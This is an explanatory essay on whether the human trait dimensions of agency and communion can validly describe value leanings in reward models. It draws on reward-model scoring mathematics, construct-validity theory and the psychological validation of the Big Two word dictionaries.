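# Whether human trait dimensions can validly measure value leanings in reward models

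## Reward models, trait dimensions and the question of validity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers train it on human preferences and then use its scores to train the language models that people talk to, so a leaning in the reward model can end up in those language models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten released reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the ten came from one developer, who had used the same preference data for both, yet one gave its top score to "Love" and the other to "Freedom".

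The developer built the first reward model from Gemma, Google's family of language models, and the second from Llama, Meta's family. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) interpret such contrasts using two dimensions that psychologists use to describe people. Agency is concern with individual goals, ability and independence, and typical words for it are "freedom" and "success". Communion is concern with relationships, care and belonging, and typical words for it are "love" and "family". On this interpretation, reward models built from Llama lean towards agency and those built from Gemma lean towards communion.

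Psychologists developed both dimensions by studying people, so the names may not mean the same thing when applied to a network that scores text.

### From base model to score

Most reward models start as a language model, which reads a text and produces a probability for every possible next word. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual conversion, in which the developer adds a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. When preference training begins, the network still contains everything the base model (the original language model) learned from its training text.

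To collect preference data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The contractors ranked the responses, and each ranking gave a set of pairs with one response preferred in each, up to 36 pairs for nine responses. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model has to learn from data that contain a good deal of human disagreement. In a cross-validation test, the reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72% of the time, and those of contractors outside the training data 70% of the time.

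What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write *r(x, y)* for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that a person prefers the first of two responses is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the Llama-based model of the pair gave "freedom" 3.359 and "love" 2.281, a difference of 1.078. Read as a Bradley–Terry prediction, this difference implies that a human judge would pick "freedom" over "love" with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−1.078)), or about 75%.

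Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce its average penalty. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. In this example, the penalty would be 0.29 if the person chose "freedom" and 1.37 if the person chose "love". Reducing the average penalty widens the score gaps that match human choices and narrows or reverses those that do not.

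In the same model, "LOVE", in capitals, scored 3.250, which makes the choice between it and "freedom" nearly even (53% to 47%). Capitalizing "love" changes the score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom" does.

### Why scores compare only within a prompt

Adding 100 to both scores makes them 103.359 and 102.281, but the difference is still 1.078 and the probability is still 0.75. In the formula, adding a constant *c* to both scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *e* to the power *c*, which cancels. Because every training pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and no one could detect it from preference data.

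*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a definition and two lemmas. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal language model under standard training, which penalizes straying too far from the starting model. The missing constant therefore does no practical harm, but it limits what anyone can infer from a score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point in describing a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

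A score of 3 for "love" under one prompt and 5 under another is therefore not evidence that the model values love more in the second case. Subtracting one score from another under the same prompt removes the constant, so researchers can compare the gap between "love" and "freedom" across prompts, or at least its direction. Raw scores from different reward models cannot be compared directly either. In the 2025 study, the average score on the "greatest thing" prompt, over the words and fragments that all ten vocabularies share, ranged from about −30 for one model to about +17 for another. This difference does not mean that the first model values everything less. The variance of the scores also differed between models, from below 0.001 to about 12.

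Researchers have found several ways around this. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converts the scores for all the answer choices to each survey question into proportions that add up to one, which removes the constant. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, count how often a model scores one member of a pair above the other, and Christian and colleagues rank the words.

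Ranking is unaffected by any shift or stretch of the scale, but it discards the size of the differences between scores. Elle writes that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same results in training, which seems too strong. The equivalence that Rafailov and colleagues prove covers only shifts. Doubling every score in the example leaves the order unchanged but raises the implied preference for "freedom" from 75% to 90%, and a language model trained against the doubled scores, with the same penalty for straying, would move further towards it. A difference in ranks therefore gives information about a reward model's preferences, but not about how strongly they will affect training.

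In a reward model, a trait such as communion is relative, not an absolute amount that a test could find. At most, the model scores communion words above other words, for a given prompt, by a wider margin than another reward model does.

### What it takes to measure something unseen

A university that wants to give grants to students from poorer homes has a similar measurement problem. It needs to measure socioeconomic status, a household's social and economic position relative to others. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use this example in *Measurement and Fairness* to explain the vocabulary of social-science measurement to computer scientists. Socioeconomic status is a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from things people can observe. The university's form might ask about last month's income, the parents' schooling and occupations, and whether the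 family owns a car. Each question is an item. Families that score high on one item tend to score high on the others, and a statistician can explain the pattern by supposing that one unobserved quantity influences all the answers. That quantity is a latent variable, which represents the construct in a statistical model.

Reliability is how consistent the scores are across repetitions, items and wordings. An income measure can be unreliable because of when wages are paid. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the British benefits system added up wages over a rolling month, so a claimant whose £1,000 wage arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

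A form can be perfectly reliable and still mislead, which is a failure of validity. A family with large savings, a valuable house and very little income will report the same low figure every time, so an income question will consistently place it among the poor. The main American professional bodies for testing define validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use (Shepard, 2016). Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation, not of the form. When the interpretation is that a score measures a named construct, the usual term is construct validity.

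In a word-list study of reward models, an item is one word offered as the answer to one prompt, and the supposed latent variable is a value leaning, a systematic tendency to score responses expressing one kind of value above those expressing another. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, but a reward model gives identical text essentially the same score every time. Its reliability therefore depends on whether its scores stay consistent under changes that should make no difference, such as rephrasing the prompt or capitalizing a letter. The American testing standards, in AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, treat variation in scores that does not fit the definition of the construct as measurement error. By that rule, most of the difference between the scores for "love" and "LOVE" is error, since capitalization has nothing to do with caring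 about other people.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Gemma-based reward models prefer communion" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The claim that reward models differ on a trait dimension can mean that they score a list of words differently. Given certain prompts, reward models built from one base model rank the listed words higher than those built from another. A researcher can check this claim about observed scores by running more prompts, words and models. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on the list's title, or on its having one.

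A difference on the word list can also mean that the models differ on the concept the list names. In that case, the leaning should also appear in responses that contain none of the listed words. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion in another city. One response focuses on the career, the other on the friends and parents left behind, and neither contains a listed word. If the concept claim is right, the Gemma-based model should tend to score the second response higher, relative to the first, than the Llama-based model does. Other explanations for a word-list difference do not predict this. "Love" may simply have been the stock answer to such questions in one base model's training text, or the listed words may differ in how common they are or in how the two vocabularies split them into tokens.

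The most ambitious reading is that the reward model has the same trait or value that people have. In people, agency and communion describe what someone wants and cares about, and psychologists expect them to show in both self-description and conduct. A reward model is more like an examiner than a person filling in a questionnaire. An examiner who gives high marks to essays about friendship prefers such essays, but may or may not be a warm person. For the trait claim to hold, the items would have to correlate with one another as they do in people and relate to other measures in the same way, in addition to the scores tracking communal content.

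The university's form shows how this can go wrong even when every item is sensible. Owning a car may be a fair sign of wealth in one country, but rich families in a dense city with good trains may not own one. If someone uses the form in that city, the answer to the same question no longer indicates the same thing. Reward models differ from human respondents much more than people in one city differ from people in another.

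### What depends on the difference

Christian and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that for open-source developers the choice of base model is "as much a consideration of values as of performance". How a developer should act on that depends on which claim is true. If reward models differ only on a word list, a developer building a coding assistant can probably ignore the difference, while one building a companion app should test the kinds of response the app will give. If they differ on the concept itself, the base model could tilt advice about work, family and independence across thousands of conversations, and it would make sense to choose another base or collect preference data that push the other way. If the trait claim is true, a developer could also use what psychologists know about agentic and communal people to predict how the reward model will behave in untested situations.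 If that claim is false, those predictions have no basis, even if the word-list result is solid.

An auditor risks mislabelling what a result measures, as tests of reward models already show. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models on social bias, safety and moral judgement, and examined five of the reward models in depth. The model that looked least biased on one dataset meant to measure gender bias had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another, so an auditor who used only the first would have passed it.

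The wording of the task could matter even more. On pairs of short everyday scenarios, one morally acceptable and one not, a 70-billion-parameter reward model called INF-ORM scored the acceptable one higher only 39% of the time, worse than guessing. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt so that it specified what kind of answer was wanted, the figure on the same pairs rose to 99.6%. They warn against reading differences between models on that test as differences in ethical judgement, although the test's name would lead an auditor to read them that way.

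## What construct validity requires

To call a score "communion" is to predict how the reward model will score other text, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what evidence justifies such a name. The four accounts that matter most here differ in how much a researcher has to show before saying that a reward model leans towards communion, and in which version of that claim the evidence can support.

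### Naming something that has no outside standard

Some tests can be checked against a standard. An employer who uses a block-building test to hire assemblers can later see who assembles well. Tests of anxiety have no such standard, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out construct validity for cases like this. Measures of value leanings in reward models also lack a standard, since nobody has a set of reward models known to be communal against which to check a word list.

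Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a "nomological network". Some of these laws relate constructs to one another, and some must relate them to things that people can observe. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) A psychologist who uses the test only to predict sweating doesn't need to defend an interpretation of it. One who says it measures proneness to anxiety does, because an ambitious student would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair the student's thinking, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.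 The near-zero correlations count against ambition, while proneness to anxiety fits all the results.

Establishing construct validity for a reward model means writing down what a label predicts before accepting it. A model that leans towards communion should favour the response about friends and parents in the promotion example. It should also favour an apology that repairs a friendship over one that protects the speaker's reputation. Models that show one of these preferences strongly should tend to show the other. The communion score should be only weakly related to things outside the concept, such as how common a word is.

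Cronbach and Meehl also treat validity as a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that require creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. Similarly, if communion scores across many reward models correlated 0.40 with a preference for common words, at most 84% of the variation in those scores could reflect communion.

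The claims about a construct that a network of this kind can support depend on what the network contains. Predictions about which texts a model prefers support the claim about the concept. The trait claim needs more, because Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute of people, though they don't rule out extending a construct beyond people. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room because one theory covers both, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. Similarly, calling a reward model communal in the human sense would need a theory that covered both how people come to care about each other and how preference training shapes a reward model.

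### Meaning, use and the steps between them

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity concerns what a score means and the actions people base on it. A score depends on the items, the respondent and the setting, so whether its meaning holds for a new group is always an open empirical question. His definition of a score also covers measures of objects and institutions, such as the quality of artworks and school dropout rates. The account therefore applies to reward models even if they are not treated as persons.

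A measure can fail by covering too little of the construct. A list of warm nouns could miss the duller side of communion, such as sitting with a sick parent or keeping a tedious promise to a friend. A measure can also fail by picking up something irrelevant. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know, which inflates their scores. A reward model's communion score would be inflated in the same way if the model ranked "love" first only because it was a stock answer.

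Messick divides the evidence into six aspects. The right-hand column below applies each of them to reward models.

| Aspect | What Messick asks for | For a communion score from a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover the important parts of the construct | The words cover care and belonging as well as affection |
| Substantive | Respondents use the processes the theory describes | The score depends on what a word means and hardly at all on its spelling or frequency |
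| Structural | The scoring rule fits how the construct hangs together | Communion words rise and fall together across models, so averaging them makes sense |
| Generalizability | The meaning holds across tasks, settings and groups | The leaning survives new prompts, new words and full-length responses |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | The score agrees with human ratings of the responses the model prefers, and is distinct from a general liking for pleasant words |
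| Consequential | Harm from using the score does not come from faults in measurement | A developer does not reject a base model because of a quirk of the word list |

The consequential aspect includes the label itself, which Messick thinks often has tacit value implications. "Communion" sounds kind, so a low score may sound like coldness. "Agency" is a worse label because in AI research it usually means that a system pursues goals on its own. A reader could take "leans towards agency" as a warning about autonomy when the finding concerns words like "freedom" and "success".

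A researcher with these kinds of evidence could assert the concept claim for a stated use. The trait claim would also need evidence that the score means the same thing in people and in reward models. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that supporting a score's meaning and supporting its use are incompatible concerns that should not share one term, whereas the professional definition that Shepard reports keeps them together. Cizek's separation is useful for reward models because a communion score could have a clear meaning but be no help to someone building a coding assistant, or it could predict user complaints without anyone knowing what it measures.

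In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes writing out the argument from score to conclusion and examining each step. Kane considers an interpretation valid when it is clearly stated and suitable evidence supports it, so a vague interpretation fails before anyone collects data. "Gemma-based reward models prefer communion" is too vague because it does not specify how far beyond the scores the conclusion is meant to extend.

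The argument would start with the scores for listed words under a few prompts and infer a stable difference in rank, assuming that the phrasing of the prompt and the form of the word don't matter. The word-list claim requires only this inference. The concept claim also requires inferences from the listed words to communal words in general, and from single words to the full responses that a reward model scores in training. The trait claim adds an inference from preferences between texts to a trait that people have. Any of these inferences can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Kane's approach is probably the most useful of the four for judging what a published result supports, because it requires more evidence for larger claims.

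The weakness of Kane's approach is that someone making a validity argument can leave out an assumption. Messick makes this point about one of Kane's examples, a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions but did not ask whether adding up the marks was sensible, even though a total lets a student offset a weak skill with a strong one. An average over communion words has the same problem, because a very high rank for "love" can hide a mediocre rank for "belonging".

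### Whether there is anything to measure

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that validity theory has made a simple matter complicated. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They consider correlations with other attributes irrelevant to validity and think validation research should study how the attribute affects the score. In another paper, Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit argue that tying validity to the strength of the evidence for an interpretation leads to absurdities. Applied to reward models, that view would mean a word list could be valid in May and invalid in June because somebody published a new experiment, although neither the list nor the reward model had changed.

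What would the attribute be in a reward model? In a simplified picture, the score of response *y* to prompt *x* from model *m* is

$$r_m(x,y) = a_m(x) + b_m\,C(y) + f_m(y)$$

where *C(y)* is how communal the response is, *f_m(y)* is the effect of everything else about it, such as length and tone, and *a_m(x)* is the prompt's constant, which cancels in any comparison under the same prompt. The leaning towards communion is *b_m*, the weight that the model gives to communal content, taken relative to the weights it gives to other things.

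On this picture, the attribute exists if *b_m* is reasonably stable. If communal content raised the score of a poem but lowered the score of career advice, there would be no single leaning to measure, although a word list would still produce a number. The causal condition requires that differences in *b_m*, not *f_m*, produce the differences in word ranks. A developer could test this by training a reward model on preference data that favour communal responses containing none of the listed words, then checking whether the listed words rose in rank.

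Psychologists can seldom run such experiments on people. In *Position*, a paper against testing AI systems with human tests, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) say machine learning has an advantage here because researchers can change a model's parameters, data or context and see how the measurement changes. They still expect the work to be slow. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that working memory was more than short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but distinct.

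The same paper describes two ways of relating a latent variable to its items, and the difference matters for word lists. In a reflective model, the latent variable ξ produces the answers:

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *λ_i*, the loading, is how strongly item *i* depends on the latent variable, *ν_i* is the item's baseline, and *ε_i* is noise. In a formative model, the variable is a weighted sum of the items plus a residual. The average rank of a set of communion words is a formative score. We can compute such an average for any list of words, even words that begin with "b", and it can't cause the ranks because it consists of them. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the average measures nothing until someone shows that the ranks have a common cause.

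In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model of differences between people does not apply to the individual person. Even if one dimension summarized how a hundred reward models differ, that would not show that any one of them computes how communal a response is. Showing that requires examining the network's internals. On this account, the concept claim therefore has the strictest requirements, and the trait claim is allowed only if the same attribute exists in people and in networks. A bare word-list difference would not count as measurement at all.

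### The case against borrowing human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that reading an AI system's score on a human test as a human trait is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing has been measured. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot has died.

Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. Psychologists propose a few traits to explain some area of human behaviour, then write items for a particular population, say English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give them to a sample. They use factor analysis, a technique for finding a few latent variables behind many answers, to estimate how strongly each item reflects each trait. They drop or rewrite weak items and repeat the process, usually keeping some data back to check the result. The link between answers and traits is therefore an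 estimate for that population, which does not include language models. When Sühr and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with people's, the example item they report was much more weakly related to its trait in GPT-4's answers.

They add that the trait itself may not transfer, even if the test items do. Human personality traits summarize regularities in the lives of people, who have bodies and social ties, and a language model's regularities may require a different summary.

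Sühr and colleagues also complain that many studies in this area run no risk of a negative result. The studies interpret average scores like people's as a human-like personality and any other scores as a different personality. Word lists have the same problem, because whichever words score highest, the averages will show a leaning towards agency, a leaning towards communion or a balance between them. None of these results would show that the dimensions don't apply. A riskier test would require the scores of communion words to correlate across models more strongly than those of equally pleasant words chosen at random.

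The worries about self-report mostly don't apply to reward models. Christian and colleagues did not give their models a questionnaire, and a reward model that scores the word "love" is not describing itself. But psychologists validated their dictionaries on what people write, while the researchers in these studies apply them to the scores a reward model gives every word in its vocabulary. The dictionaries may or may not be valid for that use.

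The heart-monitor comparison is also a bit unfair, because everyone already knows that a robot arm has no pulse, whereas it is disputed whether a reward model has anything like a leaning towards communion. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, and that some constructs for AI systems might overlap with human ones. Their remaining claim, that the burden of proof falls on whoever applies the name of a human trait to a model, seems right.

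### Trait words as descriptions of text

One reply is that a trait word can describe a model's outputs without implying an inner trait. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field. They use "construct" to mean a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", a systematic pattern in a language model's responses, and make no claim about a psychological state behind it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), of the company Evolutionairy AI, similarly apply psychometrics to AI systems in *Machine Psychometrics* without assuming that these systems are psychological subjects in the human sense.

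The history of psychology gives this reply some support. The Big Five personality traits grew out of studies of the adjectives people use to describe one another. Cronbach and Meehl allow for constructs that are close to pure description, and point out that a rough description can be the start of something better. The idea of temperature began with some objects feeling hotter than others. The mercury thermometer gave more regular results than touch, and by the time a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands, nobody treated touch as the standard. "Communion", as a label for what some reward models prefer, could be at a similarly early stage.

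The reply is stronger for reward models than for chatbots answering questionnaires, because a reward model scores text that developers intend people to read. Human readers can judge whether a response is about caring for others without a theory of neural networks. In the formula above, *C(y)* is a property of the text and only *b_m* is a property of the model. The concept claim uses the human dimension only for *C(y)*, which people are the right judges of. Most of the ontological objection therefore doesn't apply to the concept claim, though it still applies directly to the trait claim.

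Psychology often falls short of its own standard, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*. Few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test constructs with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A defender of human dimensions might therefore object to holding only AI research to the standard, and that would indeed be odd. But when there is little evidence for a trait in people, we can infer less from applying its name to a reward model.

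The descriptive reading still needs validation, because even a description of what a cluster of tests has in common can be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a researcher who merely lists the tests that go together uses no construct, but one who summarizes what they have in common is already making predictions about untried tests. In their example, a researcher builds an intelligence test from seven subtests. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, while reaction time and two other tasks do not, so the researcher concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-design test with instructions given in mime turns out to correlate with the four, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation.

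"Communion" could also be the wrong label for what a reward model scores highly. If a model ranks "love", "family" and "friendship" near the top but ranks "sunshine" and "puppies" just as high, "pleasantness" is the better summary. If it also gives a low score to a patient, practical paragraph about looking after a confused grandparent, "communion" is a poor summary even of how it scores text. Neither finding depends on whether the model has an inner life. Messick applies construct validity to every interpretation of a score, even those that involve no theoretical construct, and Ye and colleagues still require reliability and validity.

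A researcher who uses "communion" descriptively needs a different kind of validation. They have to show that the words cover the concept, that the result holds when the prompt is reworded, that simpler explanations, such as word frequency, don't account for it, and that the preference extends to new text. They don't have to show that the items correlate as they do in people, but then they can't use findings about communal people to predict what the reward model will do.

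Writers go wrong when they defend a finding as mere description and then draw a conclusion that requires more. Christian and colleagues advise that choosing a base model is partly a choice of values, and this advice depends on at least the concept claim being true.

### Dimensions built for AI systems

If human dimensions fit models poorly, researchers could look for others. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to establish the dimensions along which AI systems actually vary. Anxiety and trust might be meaningless for language models, and some dimensions that matter for models might make no sense for people. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose a profile called the Machine Mindprint, which includes calibration (whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts.

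A dimension of this sort has no human norms to misapply, but the other objections remain. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin list construct validity, reliability, sampling bias and contaminated responses among the problems their own programme faces. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not settled whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population, or what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them derived from very few pretrained ones. There are far fewer released reward models, and they also share base models, so a dimension that seems to organize them may only reflect which ones share a base model.

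A measure with a new name can also seem valid just because it agrees with similar measures. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark presented as a measure of general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on similar benchmarks. All of these benchmarks might be tracking the amount of computation used in training. A purpose-built measure of "relational preference" in reward models would have the same problem if its only support were agreement with the communion word list. It would also start with almost no network of established findings to test it against. Agency and communion have many such findings in people, and each gives researchers a chance to discover that the label doesn't fit.

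Developers can also train to the test when a measure is purpose-built. Cronbach and Meehl accept a school test as valid if the coaching that raises its scores also improves the pupil's work. If only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure. A developer could easily train a reward model to score "love" and "freedom" equally. If its preferences between pieces of advice about work and family stayed just as lopsided, the word list would no longer measure the leaning. A dimension invented for AI systems could fail in the same way.

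A few dimensions don't have to meet these requirements. One is how much a reward model's score rises when a response gets a hundred words longer, because anyone can count words and the name describes only what is measured. If the developer renames it "preference for thoroughness", it needs the same evidence as communion.

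## How agency and communion were validated in people

Psychologists have studied agency and communion for more than fifty years, mostly by asking people to describe themselves and judge one another. The word lists that researchers later applied to reward models are much newer, and psychologists validated them differently.

### From Bakan to social perception

The psychologist David Bakan helped to introduce agency and communion in 1966. Abele (2022), in *Agency and Communion as Fundamental Dimensions of Social Judgment*, quotes his description of them as "two fundamental modalities in the existence of living forms". Agency is the existence of an organism as an individual, and communion is its participation in something larger. Bakan's concept of agency was darker than today's. It included the urge to master things, but also isolation, alienation and the repression of feeling, so a word list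 based on it might include "loneliness" as well as "success".

Social psychologists adopted agency and communion to explain how people judge one another. In 1994 Bogdan Wojciszke showed that people tend to interpret their own actions in terms of competence, while observers interpret the same actions in terms of morality. Wojciszke and Abele later developed this into a model in which people give more weight to agency when they think about themselves and to communion when they judge others. Susan Fiske and colleagues used a similar pair, warmth and competence, to describe stereotypes of social groups. People may see a group as warm but incompetent, or as competent but cold.

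Wojciszke's finding may matter for reward models because the people who supply preference data judge answers that someone else wrote. If they judge answers as they judge people, they will give extra weight to communion, and a reward model will learn to do the same. But that extra weight would affect every reward model trained on the same data, so it can't explain a difference between base models.

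### One pair of names for several things

*Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) reviews the many uses of agency and communion. Other researchers have called agency "competence", "masculinity" or "instrumentality", and communion "warmth", "femininity" or "morality". Abele and colleagues note that these labels are not all equivalent. Researchers also differ in the kind of thing they measure.

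| What researchers measure | Agency | Communion | What a high score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | ambitious, capable | friendly, fair | What a person is usually like |
| Motives | influence, mastery | closeness, connection | What drives a person |
| Values | power, achievement, wealth | trust, harmony, altruism | What a person considers important |
| Judgements of others | competence | warmth | How someone seems to an observer |

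De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2018), in *Take 2 personality factors*, warn that grouping concepts from different fields under one name can hide their differences. They cite earlier work showing that traits and motives can't replace each other as explanations of behaviour.

People's traits only partly predict their values. Abele and colleagues measured both in five countries. Agentic traits correlated between 0.21 and 0.36 with agentic values, so the two shared at most 13% of their variance. Communal traits correlated more strongly with communal values, at 0.42 to 0.58. In the Chinese sample, agentic traits correlated about as strongly with communal values (0.25) as with agentic ones (0.26).

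When a reward model ranks "success" above "friendship", the ranking resembles a statement of values more than a description of traits. Knowing that a person values power and achievement reveals little about whether they are assertive or capable. Inferring a reward model's traits from its rankings therefore relies on a link between values and traits that is already weak in people, at least for agency.

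### Whether the two dimensions are separate

In the same study, the researchers also tested how the traits fit together by asking 1,808 people, most of them students, in Germany, France, Australia, Poland, China and the United States to rate themselves on 28 adjectives. They divided agency into assertiveness ("self-confident", "ambitious") and competence ("capable", "clever"), and communion into warmth ("caring", "friendly") and morality ("fair", "honest"). Other researchers call the warmth part "sociability".

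Factor analysis cleanly separated the agency adjectives from the communion adjectives. Abele and colleagues then kept the 20 best adjectives and tested how well two dimensions could reproduce the correlations between them. One measure of this is the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, with 0.90 commonly used as the minimum for acceptable fit. The two-dimension model scored 0.93 overall, but only 0.85 in Australia and 0.84 in the United States, where the samples were small (140 people each). With four facets, the index rose to 0.95 overall and 0.90 in those two countries. Abele and colleagues describe the fit as good in every country, which overstates how well the two-dimension model fit in Australia and the United States.

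Agency and communion correlated 0.33 overall in self-ratings, ranging from 0.22 in Germany to 0.54 in China. In the American sample, competence correlated more strongly with morality (0.54) than with assertiveness (0.48), the other half of agency. This difference could be noise in a sample of 140, but it is a reason not to treat all agency words as interchangeable.

Agency and communion correlate positively when people rate themselves, but negatively when people rate words. In *Towards an operationalization of the fundamental dimensions of agency and communion*, Abele, Uchronski and colleagues (2008) had 548 people in five countries rate 69 trait adjectives. The more agentic a word seemed, the less communal it tended to seem. The two results are compatible because people who call themselves capable can also tend to call themselves kind, even though the words have different meanings.

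Word ranking also limits what a researcher can learn about whether agency and communion are independent. If a list contains only agency and communion words, ranking the agency words higher pushes the communion words lower, so their average ranks must move in opposite directions even if the underlying leanings are unrelated.

The split between warmth and morality within communion almost disappears when people rate words instead of themselves. In *The role of agency and communion in humanness conceptualization* (Formanowicz, Bettinsoli and colleagues, 2023), people rated 99 trait words, and ratings for sociability and morality correlated at 0.86. In the six-country self-ratings, warmth and morality correlated at only 0.56. Formanowicz and colleagues note that word ratings probably reflect lay theories, meaning what people associate with a concept.

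The evidence for two broad trait dimensions across languages is fairly good. De Raad and colleagues analysed eleven large collections of trait words, with ratings from 7,104 people, and easily found two similar factors in each. They also report that the factors' relation to the Big Five varied between collections, and they cite an earlier study in which the pair did not appear at all. Two dimensions are a reasonable summary for describing people, but whether they also summarize differences between reward models would need to be tested separately.

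### How psychologists built the Big Two dictionaries

Researchers who looked for agency and communion in texts used to write their own word lists, which made their results hard to compare. *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced two standard lists for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts the words in a text by category.

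According to *The Big Two*, a slide summary of the paper, six to eight trained judges built word lists for agency and communion, working from a single published definition of the two. They proposed words, examined the lists' statistical properties, then dropped some words and added others. The final lists had 192 entries for agency and 184 for communion. On statistical checks in six large collections of text, the lists did at least as well as other mainstream dictionaries.

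Some entries are word beginnings, such as "achiev*", which covers "achieve" and "achievement". Word beginnings can also match unrelated words, as "win*" matches "winter" and "wing", so Christian and colleagues completed the entries by hand before applying them to reward models. Different ways of matching word beginnings and counting the matches can give markedly different results, according to *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*.

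Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues then compared the lists with existing LIWC categories. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two lists, and similarity of meaning by comparing the contexts in which the words occur. Communion was closest to affiliation, followed by friends, social life and family. Agency was closest to achievement and reward but, contrary to expectation, was not associated with power or work. The summary gives three reasons: the power category includes words for both ends of the scale, such as "rich" and "poor"; the work category includes words associated with communication, such as "collaboration" and "team"; and a person can be agentic without being powerful, for example by quitting smoking. Neither list corresponded much with unrelated categories.

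To check the agency and communion word lists against human opinion, the researchers used a data set in which 116 American adults had rated 42 professions for competence and warmth. They used about 80,000 Reuters news messages to calculate how similar in meaning each profession's name was to each list. These similarities matched the ratings fairly well, and better than those for the existing LIWC categories did.

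Finally, they applied the lists to job advertisements from a set of 20,000. In line with gender stereotypes, advertisements for male-dominated jobs contained more agentic than communal words, and the reverse was true for female-dominated jobs.

These studies support using the lists to measure how agentic or communal a text is, but they give much less support for conclusions about the writer. Comparing one word list with another mainly shows that psychologists sort words in similar ways. The professions study compares the language of news reports with people's stereotypes of jobs, and the advertisements study tests a prediction about employers' language. None of these studies shows that people who write more communal words care more about others.

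Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues also built alternative dictionaries from words associated in meaning with agency and communion, but these captured the constructs less well. Both versions are available, and the software package liwca loads the main one by default. The comparison suggests that the words people use to describe a concept differ from the words that reveal it in their writing. The alternative dictionaries might be better for a reward model scoring a one-word answer, because the word's meaning matters more there than what it reveals about a writer.

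### Pleasantness, frequency and parts of speech

Abele and colleagues designed their 2008 study because earlier researchers had not always controlled for the pleasantness and frequency of words. "Love," for example, is a communal word, but it could rank high because it is very pleasant or very common.

Abele and colleagues started with 304 trait adjectives and cut them to 69, which people in five countries rated. A word's pleasantness correlated with how communal it was but not with how agentic it was. How often a word is used was barely related to either quality. Based on these results, they proposed sets of agentic and communal adjectives that do not differ in pleasantness or frequency.

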